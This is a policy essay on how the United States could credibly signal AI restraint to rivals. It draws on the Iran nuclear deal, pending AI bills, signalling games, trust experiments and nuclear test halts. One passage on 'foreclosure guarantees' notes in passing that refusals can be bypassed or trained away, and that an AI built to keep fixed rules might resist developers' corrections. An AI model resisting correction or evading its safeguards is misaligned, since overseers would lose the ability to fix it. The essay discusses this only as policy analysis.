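In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, because Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and opposed it. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018 and reimposed the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits.

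Domestic law made the withdrawal easier. Congress had imposed many of the sanctions by statute, and the same hurdles that protect a good law from repeal had kept them in law. Obama had only suspended them, using waivers that each president had to keep renewing, so they would have returned if a president did nothing.

A statute lifting the sanctions would have strengthened the American promise, though a president could still impose new ones by declaring a national emergency. Congress would not have passed such a statute, so Obama could realistically make only a fragile promise or none. American presidents may face the same choice over AI.

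The deal did contain one penalty that was hard to block. Patell and Guest describe its "snapback" clause, under which any participant could report a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council. UN sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. They see this as a partial precedent for self-enforcing penalties. But the sanctions fell only on Iran, which could not use the clause to punish the United States for leaving.

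Iran's main protection was that it could reverse its own concessions, and in 2019 it began to exceed the nuclear deal's limits. A state that had paused AI development in return for an American promise could also restart, but the United States might have used the pause to pull ahead. That state would therefore have good reason to ask what law backed the promise before agreeing to it.

### Ranking the instruments

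The table runs from the easiest commitment to undo to the hardest.

| Instrument | What it takes to undo it | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | A decision by managers | OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models in September 2026 |
| Voluntary accord | A signatory stops complying | The White House Accord of September 2026 |
| Executive order | A new order from the same president or the next | Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked |
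| Statute | A majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two thirds of both houses to override a veto | State laws on frontier AI, which state legislatures can repeal |
| Law implementing a treaty | The same vote, usually after withdrawal from the treaty | The 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention |

A voluntary accord ranks only slightly above company policy, because a company that leaves it embarrasses itself in front of the president and its competitors. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wrote to Senate leaders with organisations such as Consumer Reports, said voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Moving up the ranking is harder than announcing a pledge. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills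 in the same month that company leaders signed the accord.

The states have gone further than Congress. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), how California carries out its law will affect AI governance around the world. States do not make foreign policy, so Beijing should not take these laws as evidence of what the White House intends. But if the federal government retreated from regulating AI, some rules would remain in place.

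A treaty binds a president less tightly than its formality suggests. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice, without asking the Senate, which had approved it thirty years earlier. Withdrawal is less complete when Congress has also passed a law to implement the treaty. The 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention makes it a crime for Americans to produce chemical weapons, and doing so would remain a crime if a president left the convention.

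A law can also stay in force while the government stops enforcing it. Brundage noted in 2024 that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible for tracking illicit use of American AI chips abroad, worked on "a shoestring budget". A later government that wanted to escape a testing law could cut the inspectors' pay instead of holding a vote on repeal, so a rival should watch the budget as well as the statute.

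Even a strict rule can be useless as reassurance if it is secret. By October 2026, the Trump administration was running what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. But the administration had not published the framework behind the system, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A foreign government would also find it hard to notice if Washington quietly relaxed the rules.

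### The AI bills before Congress

Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would put federal AI policy into statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes them as broadly similar. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

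None of the three had become law by 4 December:

- The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who cosponsored the original, has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
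- Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release that Targeted News Service carried.
- The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Its three sponsors, one of them a Republican, had published an outline on 19 November.

A bill binds nobody until it becomes law, so for now all three bills rank below a company pledge. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. Even if that Congress passes it, the president could veto it.

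If enacted, all three bills would be equally hard to repeal, but some would restrain developers more than others. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR makes restraint the default by requiring government approval before a company can release an advanced model. A government that wanted a risky model on the market would have to approve it and take responsibility. But the requirement applies only to release, and a company or an army might gain a great deal from a model that is never released to the public.

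SAFE would apply earlier in development, putting government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. For a rival worried about a sudden American lead, the clause on capability growth is the most important in any of the bills.

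A later administration could also relax such limits without asking Congress, because the law would allow CAISI to set them but not require it to. A limit might therefore last no longer than an executive order, even if the law itself stayed in force. To bind a later administration, Congress would have to write the limit into the law or make CAISI publicly justify any relaxation.

SAFE's liability rules might be more durable. They would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If injured parties could sue, they could keep pressure on developers even if an administration lost interest in enforcement. The outline also provides for civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

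Timing could weaken SAFE as evidence. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, two months before the next presidential election. Beijing would have little time to see how the government enforced the law before an election that could change who enforces it.

Hashim and colleagues describe no clause in the three bills that depends on what other countries do, and the announcement of SAFE's outline mentions none. Short summaries can omit such a clause, so the final texts will matter. Under an unconditional law, a rival benefits from American restraint whether or not it responds. A condition like the one in the Senate's 1997 position on climate gives the rival a reason to respond, but also gives American opponents of the law an excuse to drop it. CAISI's discretion could have a similar effect,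 because an administration could tighten or loosen the limits in response to Beijing's behaviour.

### When the sender becomes much stronger

Even a durable law may fail to reassure a rival that expects the sender to become overwhelmingly powerful. Patell and Guest, who write about restraint in using powerful AI, identify two problems that ordinary signals do not solve.

The power shift problem is an extreme form of the commitment problem, in which the sender becomes far stronger than its rival after making a promise. A fine that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed, and other governments might lose the means to punish it. The type shift problem is that the sender's aims may change, because new people take office or because the prospect of dominance changes what current officials want.

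Patell and Guest use a short game, shown here with invented numbers, to compare the four kinds of costly signal. The United States signals restraint, and its rival decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose 10. If the rival waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage. An aggressive United States would gain 50 by using that advantage against the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing.

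A restrained state will accept a sunk cost of up to 10, which is what it saves by avoiding the war. An aggressive state will accept up to 60, because it avoids the war and then collects the 50. The aggressive state gains more from being trusted, so it will accept any sunk cost that the restrained state would, and the rival cannot tell them apart. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the sender owes them whether or not it attacks.

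Tying hands works better because the sender is penalized only if it attacks. If the penalty is 55, an aggressive state would lose 5 by using its advantage, so it refrains. Both kinds of state will accept the penalty, so the rival still cannot tell which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to because neither would attack.

The two kinds of state would behave differently only under harsher assumptions. If an aggressive state would lose 15 by leaving its advantage unused, and the penalty for using it were above 60, it would rather go to war immediately and lose 10 than subject itself to that penalty. A restrained state would agree to be subject to it. The rival could then tell them apart, but it would identify an aggressive state only by ending up at war with it.

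Reducible costs work much as tied hands do, provided the sender forfeits more than it could win by attacking. They also do not depend on angry voters or on foreign governments that may have lost their influence. Patell and Guest suggest placing valuable assets with a third party. They propose keeping many American AI chips indefinitely in a country that the United States does not control, because an aggressive state with a fixed return date could wait for its deposit and then attack. American users could reach the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. To protect the chips while attacking its rival, the United States would have to attack the host at the same time.

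Both mechanisms fail if the value of dominance grows larger than the penalty. If AI raised that value from 50 to 500, a penalty of 55 would deter nobody. A large enough penalty would far exceed the civil fines in an AI safety law.

They also put the type shift problem into a formula. Let c be what the rival would lose in a preventive war, V what it would lose if the United States later exploited it, and p the probability that a restrained United States becomes aggressive. The rival should hold back only if

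p ≤ c / V

If the rival's loss would be 10 from the war and 200 from a later defeat, it can tolerate at most a 5% chance of such a change. That standard is hard to meet for a country that holds a presidential election every four years.

But the formula assumes that a state that turned aggressive would attack. In the tied-hands example, a penalty of 55 deters a state that became aggressive after an election just as it deters one that always was. New leaders would matter only if they valued the prize at more than 55 or could escape the penalty. This is a good reason to prefer binding law to a display of good intentions, because Congress may be able to keep a penalty in place for all future presidents, whose character it cannot choose.

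### Restricting the power to attack

Some of Patell and Guest's near-term proposals are domestic laws, though not AI safety laws. Congress could insist on a say before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent effective retaliation. It could also close the exceptions that let a president hide covert action from most of its members. The Pentagon could stop placing AI-derived weapons in its most secret class of programme, which only a few congressional leaders and their staff are told about. These rules might interest a rival's military more than any rule about chatbots, because they concern the decision to attack.

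Such a law would be difficult to draft. The War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, which Congress never passed, defined significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and end within an hour. Patell and Guest also warn that new rules on AI-derived weapons could lead rivals to think the United States was close to building some.

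A stronger approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would remove the option of attacking. American AI systems would either lack the abilities needed to dominate a rival, such as designing new kinds of weapons, or refuse to use them even if their operators ordered it. If rivals were certain of this, American intentions would not matter to them.

Nobody can yet build such a guarantee. Users can still get AI systems to do things that developers have trained them to refuse, and anyone who holds a model's parameters can cheaply train the refusals away. Even a system that only helped with ordinary science might produce discoveries with military uses, and to prevent this, developers would have to block a great deal of useful research.

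The guarantee would also have to hold when AI systems help build their successors, so each system would need to refuse to build a new one without the same restriction. Patell and Guest point out that reassuring a rival this way could make AI more dangerous, because developers want to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. A system built to resist any change to its rules might resist that correction too.

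Partial versions may be more practical. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that could fire only after an enemy had attacked. Each side would have an incentive to fool the sensors, either to unlock its own weapons or to keep the enemy's locked. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would only need to determine its location.

### Why modest reassurance may be enough

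Patell and Guest do not think rivals will need a perfect guarantee. A real government would probably doubt that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States was about to get one, and that it would use the advantage to destroy other states. Reassurance only has to reduce the combined danger enough that a preventive war no longer looks worthwhile.

Suppose a rival sees a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40% chance that the United States will get one if so, and a 50% chance that the United States will then exploit the rival. The overall risk is 6%, just above the 5% limit in the earlier example. If American reassurance lowered the chance of exploitation to 30%, the overall risk would fall to 3.6% and the rival should hold back. But if the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the chance of exploitation would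 have to fall from 50% to 5%. Modest measures therefore work best early, while people still doubt that anyone can achieve such an advantage.

Rivals may also expect to catch up eventually, so American restraint might need to last only until then. Regular diplomacy could help during that period. Officials can give a private assurance whether or not they mean it, but repeating it over several years gives the other side a chance to notice if their aims have changed.

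This argument about the use of powerful AI applies only partly to safety regulation. In Patell and Guest's game, a reassured rival only has to refrain from starting a war, which it would probably prefer to avoid anyway. In a safety agreement, it has to slow its own AI programme and risk falling behind. The same modest reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack but not to persuade the rival to match an American limit on training.

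Other differences make safety promises easier to believe. A government has its own reasons to keep rules that prevent it from losing control of AI, even after it has pulled ahead. A state that broke a safety agreement would also usually do so before it gained a decisive advantage, so its rival could still respond by dropping its own limits. The power shift problem returns if a country thinks it is one training run away from a permanent lead. It would then have the strongest motive to suspend the rule, and its rival would have the least time to react.

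### What a rival can observe

The Chinese government can read an American statute the day the president signs it, but it cannot see whether companies comply. Brundage cites Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which the company deceived regulators about a technology much simpler than AI. SAFE's evaluators would learn a great deal inside AI companies, but they would report to the US government, and a rival would see only what that government chose to release.

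Undeclared projects are even harder to detect. Patell and Guest note that a rival would need to believe both that the AI systems it knows about are safe and that there are no powerful systems it does not know about. Inspections of declared sites help only with the first belief, because a state with a secret laboratory could pass them as easily as a state without one. Brundage adds that a company might show its auditors a different model from the one that matters.

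Verification would have to cover the inputs to AI, such as chips, as well as the declared models. Suppose a country has acquired a million advanced chips and inspectors find 940,000 of them at declared sites. The other 60,000 might be broken, in storage or running a secret project. Inspectors could not tell which from the count, but they could estimate how large a hidden project could be. The estimate becomes less reliable if the country makes its own chips or buys smuggled ones.

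Brundage also proposes an international system of rewards for whistleblowers who reveal false claims about AI, modelled on the bounties that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of financial fraud. Anyone working on a secret project could expose it. But a military engineer who reported such a project to a foreign organization would face much greater danger than an accountant who reported fraud. Some people might also invent violations to collect the reward.

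Governments and companies will resist inspection because it can expose military secrets and commercial designs. Brundage suggests neutral auditors could confirm a claim without passing on the evidence behind it, or two sides could share information in small steps, each waiting for the other to respond. Inspectors already check chemical plants while protecting companies' trade secrets, which suggests the conflict between inspection and secrecy is manageable. But software is easier to copy or replace than a chemical reactor, so AI inspectors would also have to make sure the model they tested was the one in use.

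Verification would depend on domestic law. An American president who promised foreign inspectors access to private data centres would probably need Congress to give them a right of entry. The 1998 law on chemical weapons gives inspectors that right at chemical plants, but it also lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. A similar clause in an AI law would let a president keep inspectors out of the sites that a rival most wanted to see.

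## Experiments on how people read a rival's restraint

Even when inspectors can establish what a rival has done, officials have to decide what it means. Researchers have studied that judgement by showing people different versions of a rival's behaviour, or by having them play games for money, and comparing the responses. Restraint reassures people on average, but less than models of rational receivers predict, and people who distrust a rival tend to be the hardest to reassure.

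### Who a concession persuades

In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested American reactions to the Iran nuclear deal with two surveys, one in July 2015, the month Iran agreed to the deal, and another in April 2018, shortly before Trump abandoned it. In both, they varied the concessions Iran made. Participants updated their beliefs in response on average, but those who already favoured cooperation moved most, so opinion became more polarized.

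Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated skepticism, a tendency to accept evidence that fits one's wider beliefs and find reasons to dismiss evidence that does not. But polarization alone does not prove bias. Suppose two people agree that a restrained state is three times as likely as an exploitative one to make a certain concession. If one initially puts the probability that the state is restrained at 10% and the other at 50%, Bayes' rule raises their estimates to 25% and 75% after they see the concession. Both have updated correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 50.

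People might also reasonably disagree about how likely Iran would have been to make the same concessions if its intentions were exploitative. The surveys are therefore better evidence about who responds to a costly signal than about whether people who don't respond are irrational.

An American testing law might encourage Chinese officials who already want an agreement but not persuade their opponents. It would then change Chinese policy only if the officials it encouraged had enough influence.

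*Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) is a survey experiment in which a representative sample of the American public judged a foreign state that mobilized or withdrew troops. Mobilizing a small share of its army was enough to convince participants that the state was aggressive, but withdrawing even a large share did not convince them that it was conciliatory. Kim calls this a negativity bias.

Some of this asymmetry may be reasonable, because withdrawn troops can return and the remaining ones may still be able to attack. Fear of being exploited is a weaker justification. A rational receiver that fears exploitation already needs more confidence in its rival before it holds back, so if it also lowers its confidence because of that fear, it counts the same danger twice.

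If people judge AI policy as Kim's participants judged troop movements, a government that passed a safety law and later repealed it could be less trusted than one that never passed it. This is a guess, because few AI rules are as visibly threatening or reassuring as troop movements.

### A trust game with real payoffs

Survey respondents lose nothing by being too suspicious. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates, play a game in which too much suspicion could cost them money. The game was based on one of Kydd's models of reassurance.

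The experimenters paired players at random and assigned each a type, restrained or exploitative. Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was restrained, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In each of two rounds, both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate.

| Second-round outcome | Restrained player earns | Exploitative player earns |
|---|---|---|
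| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Player exploits a cooperative partner | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Neither cooperates | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Partner exploits the player | $0 | $0 |

The first round had the same structure, but its stakes ranged from a fifth of these amounts to twice them. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done and earned 50 cents for correctly guessing the partner's type.

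Kydd's model predicts that first-round cooperation will be most useful at intermediate stakes. When the stakes are low, exploitative players can risk cooperating in the first round so that they can cheat in the second. When the stakes are very high, even restrained players will not risk cooperating. Somewhere in between, only restrained players will take the risk.

The results followed this pattern. At the lowest stakes, restrained players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperation revealed little about a partner's type. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85%, but few players risked cooperating. Pairs of restrained players cooperated most often in the second round when the first round had intermediate stakes.

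Even so, they cooperated much less than the model predicts. Across all levels of trust, the share of restrained pairs in which both cooperated in the second round peaked at just over 40%. When players knew that their partner had a two-thirds chance of being restrained, it peaked at 54%. With these payoffs, a restrained player should cooperate in the second round whenever the partner is more likely than not to do the same. At that level of trust, restrained players should therefore have cooperated even if they had learned nothing from the first round.

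Individual players were less suspicious than these figures suggest, because one wary player is enough to keep a pair from cooperating. If partners decided independently, a joint rate of 54% would mean that each cooperated about 73% of the time. Caution also cost players money. In one high-trust condition, cooperating in the first round earned a restrained player an average of 91 cents over the game, compared with 65 cents for refusing. Yoder and Haynes calculated these averages from how other participants actually behaved, so the cautious players must have been wrong to fear that everyone else was uncooperative.

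Misjudgement explains part of this. Restrained players who refused to cooperate when it would have benefited them guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. The players who refused also raised their trust less after seeing a partner cooperate, by an average of 0.19 compared with 0.25.

The low-trust condition, in which players had only a one-third chance of meeting a restrained partner, may most closely resemble relations between the United States and China. In that condition, 60% to 80% of restrained pairs failed to cooperate even after intermediate stakes. Low trust thus remained a serious obstacle in the laboratory, although Kydd's model implies that smaller first steps can overcome it.

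For AI, an intermediate step might be a temporary limit on one kind of training. An exploitative government would dislike the delay, while a restrained one could survive it even if its rival cheated. A rule about labelling chatbots would probably be too easy to adopt, and a permanent halt too dangerous. But governments would have to find the right level without a payoff table, and they might disagree about how to value a month's delay.

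### A record of keeping promises

A state's past behaviour may make its next promise more believable. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans (*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*). Participants acted as policy advisers in a fictional crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu Islands. China's leader promised peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if Washington refused.

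Some participants read that China had kept a 2020 agreement to divide other islands with Vietnam, while the rest read that China had since pressed Vietnam for more. The scenario also varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region. The table shows how each change affected the average answer. The two belief scales had five points, and the scale for resisting had four.

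| What participants judged | Effect of Chinese military superiority | Effect of China having kept its earlier agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether China would leave US forces alone if Washington conceded | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Whether China would carry out its threat if Washington refused | +0.40 | No clear effect |
| How firmly the United States should resist | −0.18 | −0.29 |

A good record made China's promise more believable and did not make its threat less believable. It also made participants about 13% less willing to resist. But average confidence in the promise rose only from 1.72 to 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, so even participants who knew of China's good record were close to the midpoint.

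Greater power made the promise less believable, as the power shift problem would suggest. This effect was about half as large as that of a good record, which seemed to help about as much whether or not China was the stronger side. This offers some hope to a country that leads in AI and wants to reassure others. But regional military superiority is a much smaller advantage than the decisive one that Patell and Guest discuss, and a record of restraint might do little to reassure others about a country that had the latter.

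A domestic AI rule would not by itself earn a government this sort of reputation. In the scenario, China earned its reputation by keeping an agreement with a weaker neighbour when it could have demanded more. A government that regulates its own companies has made no promise to foreigners that it could keep or break. It could make such a promise by announcing that it would maintain a rule for two years, and keep it by maintaining the rule under pressure to drop it.

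The participants who read about the broken agreement also learned that China had bullied Vietnam, so their distrust might have come from the aggression rather than the broken agreement. Makito Takei's *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2024) separated these causes in a survey of 1,515 American adults that May. All of them read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s, but only half learned that this departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

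Participants then rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to believe that country's future commitments. News of the broken commitment lowered China's rating by 0.40 and Japan's by 0.16. The share who thought they would probably believe the country fell by 18 percentage points for China and 5 points for Japan, though the fall for Japan was not statistically significant. Americans apparently judge a rival's broken commitment more harshly than an ally's. If Chinese officials do the same, abandoning an AI commitment would cause the United States to lose more trust among them than among British officials.

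Lower credibility did not consistently make participants less cooperative. Takei also measured four other attitudes toward each country: support for the new policy, willingness to work with the government, trust in the government, and trust in its citizens. Only three of these eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and China did not lose more than Japan on any of them. Participants were still willing to cooperate on matters of shared concern. Governments might also work together on preventing AI accidents while doubting each other's promises about military use.

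### Whether people expect leaders to pay for breaking their word

The loss of trust that Takei measured is an international audience cost. An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for breaking a public promise. A promise of restraint is credible only if this cost is large enough to influence the leader and the receiver knows that it is.

Evidence that voters punish leaders for breaking peaceful promises is mixed. Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it. Quek reported a similar penalty in 2017. But Takei and Paolino, in a study published in 2023, repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues and did not find the penalty. Patell and Guest therefore still have reason to doubt that voters would hold a leader to a promise made to an adversary.

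Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, studied whether people expect a rival leader to be judged more harshly at home for backing down from a threat. They surveyed 1,404 Americans in October 2025 about a dispute with a fictional Country A. In one version, Country A's leader threatened to remove an American military base from a neighbouring country by force and then backed down. In the other, the leader made no threat. Participants estimated how the people of Country A would judge their leader.

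The share of participants who expected them to approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The fall was 27.1 points when Country A was a democracy and 30.0 when it was a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants also found the two governments' threats about equally credible. These results cast doubt on the idea that only democratic leaders can commit themselves by making threats in public, and suggest that Americans might think a Chinese leader could also suffer politically for an empty threat.

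But the experiment concerned threats. A leader who backs down from a threat may look weak, whereas one who breaks a promise of restraint may look strong to voters who dislike the rival. The researchers also asked participants directly about public opinion in Country A, so the result shows that people can recognize political damage to a foreign leader when prompted. Takei and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev paid little attention to American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis.

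Receivers can also overlook sunk costs. In a 2016 experiment, Quek found that senders who were more determined to fight were more likely to sink extra costs, but receivers did not find their threats any more credible. Similarly, a government could wrongly assume that a rival understood the cost of an AI rule because domestic companies felt it.

### Groups and perspective-taking

Leaders usually discuss a rival's behaviour with advisers. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Kertzer and three co-authors tested whether such discussion corrects individual errors, using a large experiment that compared groups with individuals. Groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm, and changed those estimates less when new information arrived. In a small group, first impressions may therefore matter more than any later signal, even a costly one.

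The adversary in that experiment was signalling resolve, so the result does not show directly how groups respond to restraint. Three further group experiments, published by Kertzer and colleagues in 2022, give more reason for concern. They examined biases that tend to make people more hawkish, including reactive devaluation, in which people think less of an offer because an opponent made it. Groups were as prone to these biases as individuals, whether or not they had a leader who made the decision. A more diverse membership did not reduce the biases much.

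Reactive devaluation could easily affect how people judge a rival's AI proposal. American officials might welcome a rule from Britain but distrust the same rule from China. Researchers could test this by showing people identical rules attributed to different countries.

Imagining how their own actions look from the other side may not help officials avoid such errors. For *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek surveyed people in China and the United States. Respondents in both countries showed signs of security dilemma thinking, and the Chinese respondents showed it more strongly. Asking people to take the other side's perspective often shifted their policy preferences towards escalation instead of cooperation.

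One possible reason is that understanding a rival's fears does not make the rival less dangerous. An American who imagines how chip restrictions look from Beijing may conclude that China has good reason to be angry and therefore to retaliate. Telling officials to show more empathy may be poor advice unless they also have a proposal that would make both sides safer.

### How officials might differ

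Most of these experiments recruited ordinary Americans or students, but officials may not respond very differently. In a 2022 study, Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on both political elites and the public. He concluded that political scientists tend to exaggerate how much the two groups differ.

The most direct evidence on signals comes from members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in 2018 that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how legislators judged a state's resolve, as they did for the public. Legislators differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and their general attitudes to foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political experience did. The Iran surveys found a similar divide among ordinary Americans, which suggests that motivated skepticism would not disappear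 if professionals read the signals. But the legislators were judging resolve, and they might respond differently to an adversary offering restraint.

Hypothetical scenarios may be less of a problem than they seem. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues reported in 2023 that making a situation more or less hypothetical did not substantially change the results of the experiments they repeated, but adding contextual detail weakened the effects. The findings may therefore not carry over fully to AI, because an official would read about a new safety law alongside news of export controls, military spending and cyberattacks. A signal that raises trust by a third of a point when presented almost alone might have no visible effect alongside that other news.

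Officials with intelligence reports would also know things that the participants did not. A testing law would be less reassuring if a report showed that a company was evading it, and much more reassuring if a report showed that the government had delayed an important military project to comply. Accurate intelligence would therefore make a sincere signal easier to believe and a false one easier to expose. But intelligence services, like inspectors, would struggle to show that no secret project exists.

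Officials also have longer to think than survey respondents. Across four studies, including an experiment on time pressure, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found that quick, intuitive judgement favours retaliation and that careful thought tends towards diplomacy. A ministry that spends months studying a foreign law might be fairer to it than a respondent who spends ten minutes on a scenario. But its officials would work in groups, start with beliefs about the rival formed over decades, and have to answer for the consequences of any mistake. An analyst who mistakes an exploitative state for a restrained one may suffer more professionally than one who makes the opposite mistake.

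Who takes part in the discussion could matter as much as what they read. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues analysed 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents made more conflictual choices as hawkish advisers came to dominate the debate, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views. A government might therefore view the same AI rule from the same rival more favourably after a change of advisers.

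No participant in these experiments judged a rival's AI rules. The experiments concerned troops, islands, a nuclear programme and sums of money, which are easier to picture than a limit on training. A useful AI experiment would recruit Chinese and American officials and vary what the rule restricts, whether the government has enforced it, and whether new chip controls accompany it. It would also need separate questions about the rival's intentions, its fear of AI, its control over its companies, and whether the official would support a matching limit at home.

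## Nuclear test halts since 1958

Governments have sometimes had to judge a rival's restraint after it stopped testing nuclear weapons. A test halt is a fair comparison for a limit on AI training, because both slow the development of better systems without removing existing ones. A test halt is easier to observe, however, because instruments in other countries can detect the ground shaking or radioactive debris from a large nuclear explosion.

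| Halt | What the state gave up | What a rival could detect | How the rival read it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and United States, 1958–61 | All tests while talks continued | Large explosions, but not small ones underground | With growing suspicion of secret tests | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| United States, June 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere | Almost any violation | Khrushchev praised it | A treaty within two months |
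| Soviet Union, 1985–87 | All tests, for almost nineteen months | Large explosions, and smaller ones once American scientists had instruments near the test site | Mostly as propaganda | The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed |
| United States, 1992 law | All tests for nine months, and most tests after that | The text of the law and any large explosion | Russia had already stopped, and China kept testing | A treaty that the US Senate rejected |

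### The halt of 1958–61

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a test series, and an American series was about to begin. President Eisenhower complained that Moscow had promised "in bold headlines" to stop and added "in small type" that it might start again if the Americans went ahead. McDonnell (2023) points out in *Working with the Adversary* that each country normally spent months analysing one series and preparing the next, so the Soviet Union gave up little at first by stopping.

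Even so, the offer was reassuring in one respect. A Pentagon memorandum estimated that the United States led in weapons design and that its lead would shrink if both countries kept testing, so a mutual halt would have preserved it. McDonnell finds it puzzling that Moscow proposed a halt. American officials seem to have spent little time on what the offer implied about Soviet intentions. They argued instead about which side would gain militarily and how refusing would look to the rest of the world.

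In August 1958 Eisenhower agreed to stop nuclear testing on 31 October, and both sides then tested as much as they could. He had already enlarged the summer test series in case a halt followed, and the United States held another series in the autumn. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in the first days of November. Eisenhower chose to overlook the November tests. A pause in AI training that governments announced months ahead might cause a similar rush.

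The American autumn tests also made the halt harder to trust. American scientists had believed that seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground, could detect underground explosions as small as 5 kilotons. By January 1959 they had used data from the tests to revise that limit to around 20 kilotons, more than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Washington demanded more inspections inside the Soviet Union, and Moscow would not accept them.

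American officials grew more suspicious without any proof of Soviet cheating. In April 1961 the intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would have been too damaging politically. A month later Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff wrote that the real military case for testing was the growing risk of secret Soviet tests. A halt that nobody can verify may become less reassuring the longer it lasts, since a secret violator gains more each month its rival waits. The United States had also interpreted the halt loosely. Eisenhower had approved experiments for January 1960 with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT.

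In June 1961 Khrushchev told Kennedy in Vienna that he would accept no more than three inspections a year. Kennedy then told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the talks while making the Soviets seem responsible. Moscow resumed testing on 1 September, despite promising in 1959 to refrain as long as the United States and Britain did. The United States followed two weeks later. McDonnell attributes the collapse to the verification problem, worsening relations over Berlin, and a shift on both sides from seeking a treaty to avoiding blame. Still, the halt had lasted almost three years without a treaty or any inspections.

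### Kennedy's pledge of June 1963

Both countries resumed heavy atmospheric testing. On 10 June 1963, in *American University Commencement*, Kennedy (1963) announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The pledge risked little because the United States had finished a large atmospheric series the previous autumn, could still test underground, and would soon have noticed any Soviet test in the atmosphere.

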